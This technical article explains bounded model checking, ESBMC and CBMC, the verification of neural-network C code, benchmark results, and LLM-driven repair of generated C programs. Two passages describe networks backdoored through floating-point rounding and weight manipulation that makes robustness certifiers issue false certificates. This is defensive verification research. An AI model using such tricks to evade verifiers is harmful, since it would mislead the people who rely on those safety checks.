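# Bounded model checking of neural networks and AI-generated code

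## How bounded model checking works and what its verdicts mean

Bounded model checking (BMC) is an automatic method for finding errors in hardware designs and computer programs. The user supplies a program, a property it should have (for example, that it never writes outside an array) and a number k, the bound. The tool checks whether any execution of up to k steps, on any input, violates the property. It translates this question into one logical formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver. If a violation exists within the bound, the user gets a counterexample, which consists of concrete inputs and the sequence of states that leads from them to the error. If none exists, the property holds for all executions of up to k steps, and the result extends to longer ones only under further conditions. Chip makers adopted the method in the early 2000s. Researchers now also apply it to C programs,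 including neural network code and programs written by language models.

### From decision diagrams to SAT solving

BMC grew out of model checking, a term that Clarke and Emerson coined in the early 1980s. A model checker treats a system as a finite state machine. For a program, a state is the value of every variable and the current position in the code, and a transition relation determines which states can follow each state. The checker explores every state the system can reach and tests the property in each one, so it covers behaviours that a test suite can miss.

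Model checking is difficult because even a small circuit can have a huge number of states. A circuit that counts in n bits needs roughly n gates but has 2ⁿ states. According to *Bounded Model Checking*, a 2003 survey by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, early checkers listed states one at a time and could handle a few million. Symbolic model checkers instead represented a set of states as a Boolean function that is true for exactly those states, and stored the function as a compact graph called a binary decision diagram (BDD). They could handle systems with 10²⁰ states or more. But a BDD can grow exponentially, and its size depends heavily on the order of the variables, which engineers often had to choose by hand.

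In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, replaced BDDs with a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that no such values exist. The solver only has to find one bad execution, so it needs no representation of the full set of reachable states. They listed four advantages: the method finds counterexamples quickly, the counterexamples have minimal length and are therefore easier to read, it uses less memory, and nobody has to pick a variable order. On a 16-bit multiplier, the better of two BDD-based checkers spent 1,741 seconds on output bit 7 and exceeded a gigabyte of memory on bit 8. With the best of the SAT procedures they tried, the new method finished all 16 output bits in 1,066 seconds and never used more than 5 megabytes. They had picked examples on which BDDs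 perform badly, so these figures overstate the method's general advantage. Industrial comparisons also favored SAT, but by a smaller margin. In an Intel study that the 2003 survey quotes, a SAT-based checker finished 14 of 17 circuits and a BDD-based one finished 10, both in their default configurations.

A BDD-based checker stops when a further step adds no new states, and at that point the property holds for executions of every length. A bounded search has no such stopping point, so finding no counterexample within the bound does not by itself prove the property. The 1999 paper describes an attempt to prove that every request eventually succeeds in a circuit that shares a resource among several users, but the method could establish only that no counterexample of length 5 or 10 exists. In 2003 Biere and colleagues wrote that the method usually could not reach bugs beyond about 80 clock cycles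 in reasonable time.

### The formula

Write I(s) for "s is an initial state", T(s, s′) for "the system can move from s to s′ in one step" and P(s) for "the property holds in s". For a bound k, the formula is

$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k}\neg P(s_i)$$

The first term requires the execution to start in one of the system's initial states. The middle term joins k copies of the transition relation with "and", so each state must follow from the one before by an allowed transition. The last term uses "or" to require that the property fail in at least one of the k + 1 states. Any solution is a counterexample, since the values of s₀, s₁ and so on give the execution state by state. If the formula has no solution, no execution violates the property within k steps.

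The 2003 survey gives a small example in which two processes share a resource. A state consists of two bits, one per process, each equal to 1 while that process is using the resource. Both start at 0. The property is that the state 11 never occurs, but the design contains a faulty transition from 10 to 11. At k = 1 the formula has no solution, because one step from 00 leads only to 01 or 10. At k = 2 the path 00, 10, 11 is a solution.

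In practice tools start at a small bound and raise it. That is why the first counterexample is also a shortest one. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023) adds that each new check can take for granted that the earlier states are free of errors, which makes it simpler. (Properties of the form "something eventually happens" need a different last term, since a counterexample there is an infinite execution. The formula represents it as a path that loops back to one of its own earlier states.)

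### A loop worked by hand

For software, the bound usually counts loop iterations instead of single steps. The tool unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body. Consider an array of four elements and a loop that runs five times:

```c
int a[4];
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The valid positions in the array are 0 to 3. Each copy of the body gets its own version of the counter, so i₀ = 0, i₁ = i₀ + 1 and so on. Each write has a check that the position is between 0 and 3. In the first four copies the counter is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every check passes. In the fifth copy the counter is 4, the loop condition 4 < 5 still holds, the program writes to a[4], and the check fails.

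A tool that stops after four copies therefore misses the error. Its verdict depends on the unwinding assertion, a check after the last copy that the loop condition is now false. Here the counter has reached 4, so the condition 4 < 5 is true and the assertion fails. If the user turns the assertion off, the tool ignores every execution that would need a fifth iteration.

| Program | Copies | Unwinding assertion | Report |
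|---|---|---|---|
| i < 5 | 4 | on | Array checks pass; unwinding assertion fails |
| i < 5 | 4 | off | Verification successful |
| i < 5 | 5 | on or off | Array bound violated, with i = 4 |
| i < 4 (corrected) | 4 | on | Verification successful, for every execution |

The "successful" verdict in the row with the assertion off holds for the executions that the tool examined but not for the whole program. In *CBMC*, a guide to the older C checker of that name, its developers Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) give a similar example of a locking routine with a loop of unlimited length. CBMC finds a bug in it at a bound of two but not at a bound of one. They describe this way of working as bug hunting only. CPAchecker, another verifier for C, has three verdicts. According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), its bounded mode returns FALSE when it finds a violation, TRUE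 when it finds none and has fully unrolled every loop, and UNKNOWN otherwise. It would have to return UNKNOWN for the four copies above.

### When a bounded result is a full proof

The verdict in the last row of the table is a proof in the ordinary sense. If all checks and the unwinding assertions pass, no execution is longer than those the solver has covered. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) states that for ESBMC, the SMT-based checker described below, the guarantee is unconditional for that program when the unwinding assertions pass, but otherwise holds only up to the bound. The paper's example is an implementation of the encryption standard ML-KEM, whose loops run over exactly 256 coefficients. The maximum number of iterations need not be visible in the code. Kroening and colleagues run CBMC on a binary search through 16 elements, where the number of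 iterations depends on the data, and CBMC itself proves that an unwinding limit of six is enough.

More generally, every finite system has a completeness threshold, a bound such that if no error occurs within it, none occurs at all. For a property that must hold in all states, the threshold is the number of steps needed to reach the most distant reachable state. Computing it exactly is often as hard as the original problem, so tools use an overestimate that a SAT solver can compute, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. This overestimate can be too large to be useful. In a system where every state leads directly to every other, one step is enough to reach any state, but the longest path without repetition goes through all of them.

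For loops with no useful limit, the main alternative is k-induction, which has two parts. The base case is the BMC formula above: if it has no solution, the property holds in the first k + 1 states of every execution. The inductive step is a second formula that must also have no solution:

$$\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k}\bigl(P(s_i)\wedge T(s_i,s_{i+1})\bigr)\;\wedge\;\neg P(s_{k+1})$$

This formula describes k + 1 consecutive good states followed by a bad one. If no such sequence exists, k + 1 consecutive good states can only be followed by another good state. Every execution begins with k + 1 good states, so the property always holds.

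The second formula omits the initial condition I, so the sequence may begin in a state that the program can never reach, and a true property can fail the test. Suppose a 32-bit unsigned counter x starts at 0 and grows by 2 on each pass through an endless loop, and the property is that x never equals 7. The property is true because x is always even. But the formula doesn't rule out odd values, so the solver can return x = 5 followed by 7 for k = 0, then 3, 5, 7 for k = 1, and similar sequences until k is around two billion. A failed inductive step is therefore not evidence of a bug, and it leaves open whether the property holds. The remedy is a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the loop and that each pass preserves. Here the invariant "x is even" passes induction immediately and implies that x is not 7. Much of the difficulty of proving programs correct lies in finding such invariants,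 which in 2003 was typically done by hand.

### What ESBMC adds

ESBMC began as a fork of CBMC 2.9 (2008). *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) introduced it, under the name ESW-CBMC, as an extension of CBMC with a different kind of solver. At the time, CBMC broke every number into bits, so a single 32-bit addition became a small circuit of Boolean operations. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts formulas that contain additions, comparisons and array accesses directly, and it has special procedures for each. It can establish that x + y equals y + x without reasoning about individual bits. The 2009 paper reported that, in experiments by ESW-CBMC's own developers, the tool scaled significantly better than CBMC on embedded software.

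The two programs have since become somewhat more alike, because CBMC can now use SMT solvers too. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC*, still list four advantages of their tool: a wide choice of SMT solvers, support for nine programming languages against CBMC's four, integration with language models, and a single engine for both BMC and k-induction. Cordeiro is ESBMC's founding developer, a conflict of interest that the survey discloses.

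ESBMC first parses the C code with the Clang compiler front end and converts it into a simpler "GOTO program", in which loops and branches become conditional jumps. It then executes this program symbolically, unrolling the loops and giving each assignment a fresh variable, like i₀, i₁ and i₂ above, and passes the resulting equations to the solver as an SMT formula. The user does not have to write the properties for common errors. According to its project page, ESBMC checks by default for invalid pointers, out-of-bounds array accesses, division by zero and violations of any assertions in the code, and it can also check for memory leaks, integer overflow and floating-point operations that yield "not a number". In one example on that page, a program allocates two blocks of memory and writes to one of them. ESBMC reports that the allocation can fail and return a null pointer, which ordinary testing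 would rarely trigger.

A verdict depends as much on which checks are on as on the bound. Kroening and colleagues run CBMC on a function that computes the absolute value of an integer, and it prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" even though it has verified nothing, because the code contains no assertions and the built-in checks are off. With the overflow check on, CBMC finds within milliseconds that the input −2,147,483,648 has no positive counterpart in 32 bits. Success can also be misleading when users add assumptions to restrict the inputs to a range. If no input satisfies an assumption, every later check passes.

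The tool finds that overflow only because it models 32-bit integers as the machine does, rather than as unbounded mathematical integers. ESBMC can also model floating-point numbers as processors do, following the IEEE standard. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so a loop that adds 1 until a total exceeds that value never ends. A checker that modelled the total as a real number would miss this. However, *Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023) lists the choice between fixed-point and floating-point encoding among the parameters an ESBMC user has to configure, and a verdict under a fixed-point encoding may not hold for code that runs in floating point.

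### What it costs

Bounded model checking is computationally demanding partly because it copies the loop body once for each iteration up to the bound. The formula grows in proportion to the bound, and real loops can require very large bounds. *Proving Safety with Trace Automata and Bounded Model Checking* (2014) discusses a loop that runs a million times. The unwinding assertion fails at every smaller bound, so a proof by unrolling needs all million copies. If the number of iterations is an arbitrary 32-bit input, the proof needs 2³² copies. Nested loops multiply the number of copies, so a hundred iterations inside a hundred require ten thousand copies of the inner body.

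The other part is how hard the formula is to solve, which its size predicts poorly. In the 2003 survey's version of the multiplier test, output bit 7 at a bound of 8 took 7 seconds and output bit 8 at a bound of 9 took 29. Modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable and derives everything that follows from the guess. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Better solvers have greatly extended what bounded model checking can handle. Of 13 IBM hardware designs in the survey, the solver GRASP failed on three even after special tuning, while its successor Chaff solved all 13 untuned, the slowest in 380 seconds.

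No solver is fast on every formula. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such an algorithm or shown that none exists. Theorists also had a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT, the version with three variables per clause, requires time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted it, and OpenAI published a separate refutation the same week. Practical solvers have gained nothing so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer's memory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards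 Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL.

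## Checking the code of a neural network with ESBMC

### From a trained network to a C program

A trained neural network is a fixed function built from layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by constant weights, adds the products to a constant bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Since training has set the weights and biases, the network can be written as a C program of arrays, loops and a few function calls. Converters such as onnx2c and keras2c generate this program, mainly for microcontrollers.

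To check it, the user replaces the concrete input with an unknown one, restricts the unknown to the inputs of interest, and asserts something about the output. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, give the example of a classifier with two inputs and two output scores, where the higher score determines the class. In outline:

```c
float x1 = nondet_float(), x2 = nondet_float();
float y1, y2;
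assume(x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 2);
assume(x2 >= -0.5 && x2 < 0.5);
network(x1, x2, &y1, &y2);
assert(y2 > y1);
```

Here `nondet_float()` stands for any floating-point value, and `assume` discards the inputs outside the two ranges. If the assertion can fail, the solver returns two input values for which the network does not choose class 2.

The property that researchers check most often is adversarial robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input c, within a distance ε, if it gives every input that close to c the same class as c:

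$$\|x-c\|\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;\arg\max f(x)=\arg\max f(c)$$

In the C program, the assumptions describe the region around c, and the assertion requires the score of c's class to remain the highest. The property concerns a single input, so certifying a thousand test images takes a thousand checks. It also requires only that the class stay the same, not that it be right.

The numbers of layers and neurons are fixed, so every loop has a known limit. ESBMC can unroll all the loops, and a "successful" verdict then covers every execution. The difficulty is the size of the arithmetic formula. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 neurons performs 4,096 multiplications. Encoding one 32-bit floating-point multiplication exactly as the processor performs it takes up to 576 one-bit products for the 24-bit significands, before any adding or rounding. Each ReLU also adds two cases, so n ReLUs allow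 up to 2ⁿ combinations.

### Why check the code at all

Most specialised neural network verifiers avoid floating-point arithmetic by treating the network as a function over real numbers, but the program that implements the network rounds the result of almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but it sometimes does in 32-bit floating point.

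At x = 15, SoftSign returns 15/16, or exactly 0.9375. For a slightly larger input, about 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, which has no 32-bit representation. It lies halfway between two numbers that do, 16.00000191 and 16.00000381, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to the larger. The denominator is then too big, so the quotient is about 0.93749994, less than at x = 15. An assertion that SoftSign never decreases therefore fails in C, although a proof over the real numbers would be correct.

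A drop of 0.00000006 rarely changes a classification, but such errors might still invalidate a robustness proof. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has been proved correct for real-valued networks. For each of three image classifiers, Murray found inputs that the certifier declared robust although the 32-bit network classified a nearby input differently. The distances were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, however, while the usual values of ε for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. At the usual values, a search among ordinary 8-bit images did not refute any certificates.

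The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who controls the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. This has almost no effect in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large values cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were false. For two other classifiers manipulated in the same way, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false.

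Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine they run on. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, for example, gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Changing the order of additions can also change the result. A network can contain such a sum and change its behaviour depending on the result. Every verifier they tested missed these backdoors.

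Rounding is thus a serious concern for networks from an untrusted source, but a much smaller one for ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues write that it can invalidate many real-valued safety proofs, but their data suggest that this is uncommon in practice. They took 208 verification tasks for which real-valued verifiers had found counterexamples and translated them into C. In all but two tasks, at least one counterexample still worked.

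Even a proof about the C code may not hold on the device that runs the network, because the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of basic floating-point operations and of functions such as `expf` to the implementation. The results can change if the compiler reorders additions or the device uses a different math library.

### QNNVerifier and quantized networks

QNNVerifier was an early tool for this purpose. Researchers in Manchester and at the University of Amazonas, where ESBMC's developers also work, built it on top of ESBMC. It was mainly for quantized networks, which store numbers in fewer bits to save memory and energy. Many of these networks use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the numbers of bits before and after the binary point are fixed.

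QNNVerifier first converts the network to C, and the user adds assumptions and assertions. Frama-C, a separate analysis tool, then computes a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. QNNVerifier adds these ranges as further assumptions to reduce the solver's search. It then replaces the arithmetic with fixed-point operations of the chosen width, and replaces smooth activation functions such as tanh with lookup tables. The supplied tables are accurate to within 0.002. Finally, ESBMC checks the resulting code. Its verdict applies exactly only to a device that uses the same tables.

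Song and colleagues tried QNNVerifier on three small to medium networks: a three-layer classifier of iris flowers, a four-layer classifier of character images, and a network from ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark whose networks issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. (They say the ACAS Xu network has six layers of 300 neurons each, but ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons in total.) On ACAS Xu, they found QNNVerifier faster than Marabou, an SMT-based verifier for real-valued networks, and about as fast as Neurify, which propagates ranges through the layers. QNNVerifier ran considerably faster with Yices than with the other three solvers, and it had trouble completing most runs with Z3.

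For the most common kinds of real-valued network and property, verification is NP-complete. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantized networks, with every bit taken into account, is PSPACE-hard. In the worst case, it is therefore at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP and is probably larger. Using fewer bits does not reliably make verification faster. Song and colleagues found that verification time grew with word length only below 16 bits, and only for some properties.

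### Eight verifiers on 912 tasks

Three networks are too few to show how well the approach works in general, and a verifier's answer is hard to judge when the correct answer is unknown. Manino and colleagues therefore built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers, of which 450 are safe and 462 contain a violation. These researchers all help develop ESBMC, but they report that they did not change it for the study and treated it as an external tool.

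They obtained the answers for mathematical and activation functions by running the code on all possible 32-bit inputs. Other tasks were designed to have a known answer. One group encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks. The clause "A or not B", for example, becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(B − A). With 1 for true and 0 for false, this gives 1 when A is false and B is true, the only case in which the clause fails, and 0 otherwise. Further neurons reject inputs other than 0 and 1. The network can then reach a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution, and the researchers generated each formula so that they knew whether it had one. The answers for the 125 safe tasks taken from an existing competition are less certain because they come from real-valued verifiers.

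Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. The 2024 version of each tool ran with the settings its developers had chosen for SV-COMP, the yearly competition of software verifiers.

| Verifier | Correct | Missed violations | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
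| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

ESBMC gave the most correct answers of the four tools that made no mistakes. It ran out of time on 539 of the other 750 tasks and out of memory on the remaining 211. CBMC solved more than twice as many tasks as ESBMC, but a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

All of CBMC's errors were false alarms, many of them caused by how it handles math functions such as `tanhf`. CBMC often lets the result of such a function be any number, or any number in a plausible range, and then finds a "violation" that the real function could never produce. When the researchers supplied the source code of these functions from the MUSL library, CBMC's false alarms fell from 121 to 25, while its correct answers fell only from 371 to 354. It also raised false alarms on some of the logic networks,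 which call no such functions. A user can easily detect a false alarm by running the program on the reported inputs. When the researchers did so, no violation occurred. This check can't detect missed violations, such as PeSCo's ten, because the tool reports no inputs for them.

### Where the method stops scaling

| Task category | Tasks | ESBMC correct | CBMC correct (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 72 | 69 (7) |
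| Activation functions | 57 | 27 | 23 (33) |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 25 | 22 (33) |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 16 | 55 |
| Logic (SAT ReLU) networks | 96 | 16 | 41 (24) |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6 | 45 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 0 | 36 (24) |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 0 | 80 |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 |

ESBMC can check most of the single layers tested, which have 2 to 10 inputs, but very few complete networks. The Lipschitz-bounded networks, whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input, have two hidden layers of 4 to 24 neurons. ESBMC solved 16 tasks on these networks, ten of them on the narrowest ones, which have fewer than 80 parameters. With wider layers it solved only unsafe tasks, where one counterexample is enough. In the polynomial category, where networks approximate a curve, it solved only the six simplest tasks.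 It solved none of the 331 tasks in the two categories taken from practical applications, whose networks have 32 to 256 neurons per hidden layer.

On logic networks with more than about 6,000 parameters, ESBMC's memory use dropped sharply. Manino and colleagues think ESBMC spent its 900 seconds building the formula and never reached the solving stage, which needs more memory. If so, a faster solver alone would not help with these networks.

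Real-valued verifiers work on much larger networks, and some can handle over a million neurons. They propagate lower and upper limits through the layers, usually on a graphics processor. If the limits on the output are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem in two, for example by treating a ReLU as active in one half and inactive in the other, and tries again. These verifiers compete each year in VNN-COMP. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks in the main track, including all 18 on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Vibecheck, which its developers generated with the coding agent Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108.

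The logic networks allow the closest comparison with ESBMC, because Manino also contributed a set of them to VNN-COMP. Four tools, including the top two, solved all 100 tasks, with formulas of up to 100 variables and about 100 seconds per task. ESBMC solved 16 of the 96 C versions and none with more than eight variables. The tasks are not identical and the winning tools had graphics processors, but neither difference is nearly enough to explain the gap.

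These results hold for real-valued networks, and rounding causes problems even in the competition. In earlier years, a counterexample could miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it is exact in one fixed version of the software that runs the network.

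One method between the two extremes, by Murray, keeps a fast real-valued check and adds a proven limit on how far rounding can move the outputs. The resulting certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the earlier experiments had refuted. For most of the networks tested, accounting for rounding ruled out few certificates. The certifier covers only networks of fully connected layers with simple activation functions. For robustness, this method currently looks more practical than checking every bit of the C code. ESBMC remains useful for small components and for errors that a real-valued model cannot represent, such as an out-of-bounds array access.

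### ESBMC's wrong verdicts over the years

ESBMC's clean result in 2024 was new. Manino and colleagues also ran its older and newer competition versions on the same 912 tasks:

| Version | Correct | Missed violations | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 | 586 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 | 176 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 | 181 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 | 671 |
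| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 | 798 |

In 2022 the number of correct answers doubled, but wrong ones rose to 315. ESBMC reported 584 programs as safe that year, and 234 of them were not. The developers traced the rise in wrong answers to a faulty implementation of k-induction, the extension meant to prove properties for executions of every length. It accepted many programs without a valid proof, so many of the correct "safe" verdicts from those two years were probably lucky. The bug doesn't explain all the wrong verdicts, since the 2021 version already gave 115.

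The developers discovered the fault only when they released NeuroCodeBench 1.0, the smaller first version of the benchmark, in 2023. SV-COMP adopted it for 2024, and developers of several tools corrected their errors before the competition. A clean score on tasks that developers have seen is weaker evidence than one on new tasks, but 305 of the 912 tasks in version 2.0 were new, and the 2024 version of ESBMC made no mistakes on those either. Still, a good record for one version is limited evidence about the next. The version after that missed ten violations, and the one that followed made no errors but solved only half as many tasks.

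Outside such benchmarks, a wrong "safe" verdict is hard to notice. In VNN-COMP 2026, the tool ACT reported that the property held in all 200 tasks on vision transformers, while the next best tool could prove only 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. SV-COMP asks for evidence with each verdict, but other verifiers check that evidence and can also be wrong, so Manino and colleagues relied only on their known answers. A stricter remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, is to require a proof from any tool that reports that a property holds.

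## ESBMC-AI: repairing generated C programs

Full neural networks are too much for ESBMC because their code is almost entirely arithmetic. The programs that language models write for everyday tasks suit it better because they are short and many of their errors concern memory, which ESBMC checks by default. A counterexample only shows where a program goes wrong, so ESBMC-AI uses a language model to fix it. *A New Era in Software Security* (Tihanyi, Charalambous and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025) describes the tool and reports tests on programs that language models wrote.

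### The repair loop

ESBMC-AI works in four steps:

1. ESBMC checks the program. If it finds no violation, the process ends.
2. ESBMC-AI puts the source code, the violated property, the stack trace and the counterexample into a prompt. Experts wrote a separate prompt for each type of error.
3. The language model returns a rewritten program.
4. ESBMC checks the new program. If it finds another violation, the new counterexample goes into the next prompt, and so on until the program passes or the attempts run out.

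Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024) reproduce an early prompt in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*. The prompt contains an assurance that ESBMC is always correct, along with instructions to add a null check for every memory allocation and to provide code without comment.

Tihanyi and colleagues illustrate the loop with a short program. It stores 77 in x, the cube of x in y and the square of y in z, all as `int` variables. It then divides z by 1,000 and stores the result in an unsigned integer, r.

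The value of y is 456,533. Its square is 208,422,380,089, about 97 times the largest value a 32-bit `int` can hold. C leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. On most machines z wraps around to −2,031,017,415, and r becomes 4,292,936,279 instead of 208,422,380.

GPT-3.5 detected no problem in this program. When it was prompted specifically about overflow, its output stated that the square fits into 32 bits. It also miscalculated the square as 208,598,234,889, a figure the paper repeats as correct. ESBMC reported an overflow in `y * y`. With that report in the prompt, GPT-3.5 changed y and z to 64-bit integers, and the new version passed verification. Because the program has no loops and no inputs, ESBMC's second verdict covers every possible execution.

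Besides this automatic mode, ESBMC-AI has a chat mode, in which the model explains an error and the developer writes the fix. Tihanyi and colleagues released version 0.5.1 with the paper. The project's website now presents ESBMC-AI as a general platform for developing repair methods.

### What counts as a vulnerable program

The test programs come from FormAI, a collection of 112,000 C programs written by GPT-3.5 and introduced in *The FormAI Dataset* (2023). The programs range from string handling to table games and network management. ESBMC flagged 51.24% of them. Cordeiro co-authored both FormAI and the repair study, so the checker, the test programs and the repair tool come from overlapping groups.

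The original labels rest on a 30-second check at a bound of 1. For the repair study, Tihanyi and colleagues took 50,000 programs and ran ESBMC on them again, for up to 500 seconds each and with no limit on the bound. This time it flagged 31,801, or 63.6%. (The sample apparently includes programs from FormAI's successor, since the name of one example file refers to the model Falcon-180B.)

ESBMC reported 62,585 violations in these programs, about two for each flagged program. Null pointers account for 23% and unsafe `scanf` calls for 22%. A null-pointer violation typically occurs when a program allocates memory and uses it without checking that the allocation succeeded. A `scanf` violation is typically a call that reads text into an array without limiting the length, so a long input overwrites the memory after the array.

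Both are real errors, but their importance depends on where the program runs. Small memory requests almost never fail on a desktop computer, and a player who overflows a buffer in their own card game harms nobody else. In a network service, the same `scanf`-style error could let an attacker take control. In these studies, "vulnerable" means that ESBMC found some input or system response that makes the program violate a property, whether or not anyone could exploit the error. A program that passes may still have other kinds of vulnerabilities. *How secure is AI-generated Code* (2024) notes that SQL injection, for example, is generally outside the scope of bounded model checkers, because they would need a model of how a database interprets text.

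That paper introduced FormAI's successor, which contains 331,000 programs written by nine models, including GPT-4o-mini. ESBMC flagged at least 62.1% of them. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found a similar share for somewhat newer models. They gave each of seven models 500 security-related tasks in C and Python and flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 answers. The rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 49.2% and GPT-4.1 at 54.0%.

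Blain and Noiseux used a tool from their own company, COBALT, instead of ESBMC. It searches for suspicious patterns and then, where it can, uses an SMT solver to check whether the suspected error is possible. When a program requests memory for n integers, the solver looks for a 32-bit value of n that makes the size overflow. Such a value always exists, but the formula, as they describe it, doesn't establish that n can take that value when the program runs. Their "formally proven" findings are therefore weaker evidence than an ESBMC counterexample, which includes a path through the program. However, they triggered six of seven selected errors by running the code.

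These percentages come from different tasks, tools and settings, so they don't show whether newer models write safer code. They also lack a human baseline. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) provides one by comparing 7,223 C++ programs from three open-weight models with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-contest tasks. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, and among those it flagged 56.9% of the AI programs and 60.1% of the human ones.

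The order reversed when Mahmud and colleagues ran the programs on test inputs with sanitizers, compiler features that report memory and arithmetic errors as they happen. The sanitizers caught errors in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. The results differ partly because ESBMC allows every input, including those the task rules out. For example, one program reads the number of items, n, and computes n − 1. ESBMC reported an overflow for n = −2,147,483,648, a value no test would contain. ESBMC reported integer overflows in 1,261 of the 2,058 programs it flagged. A high ESBMC rate is thus poor evidence that AI code is worse than human code, though the sanitizer results suggest that the code from these three models was worse.

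### What GPT-4o repaired

Tihanyi and colleagues report giving GPT-4o one attempt to repair each of 1,337 programs with eight common types of error. Afterwards, 1,044 programs (78%) passed ESBMC's check, 237 failed, and ESBMC reached no verdict on the other 56.

| Type of error | Programs | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below lower bound | 182 | 174 | 95.6% |
| Buffer overflow on `fscanf` | 241 | 220 | 91.3% |
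| Buffer overflow on `scanf` | 175 | 160 | 91.4% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86.5% |
| Null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80.3% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 71.2% |
| Forgotten memory (leaks) | 187 | 91 | 48.7% |
| Array index above upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41.0% |

The shares here are calculated from the counts. The paper gives slightly lower shares for `scanf` (90.40%) and addition (70.27%). The text of the preprint and the conference slides also swap the two array rows, but the paper's explanation fits only the order shown here.

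Errors at the lower bound are easy to fix because they usually have the same simple cause. The program reads a line of text and deletes the last character, at position length − 1, which is −1 if the line is empty. An `if` statement that checks the length first prevents the error.

The correct upper bound depends on how much data can arrive, but models often just added one to the existing limit. In one program, ESBMC reported that the number of bytes received could exceed the valid positions of an 80-element buffer. After the attempted repair, it reported the same error with a limit of 81. A hurried human reviewer might have accepted this patch, so it is useful to run ESBMC again after a repair.

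When a model repairs an overflow, the error tends to move to another operation. In (A + B) × 1000, for example, the model can make the addition safe but leave a multiplication that overflows. A second attempt raised the success rate for addition errors to 88%. Memory leaks also tended to reappear on another line, and the error trace often led into library functions such as `strcpy`, whose code was not in the prompt.

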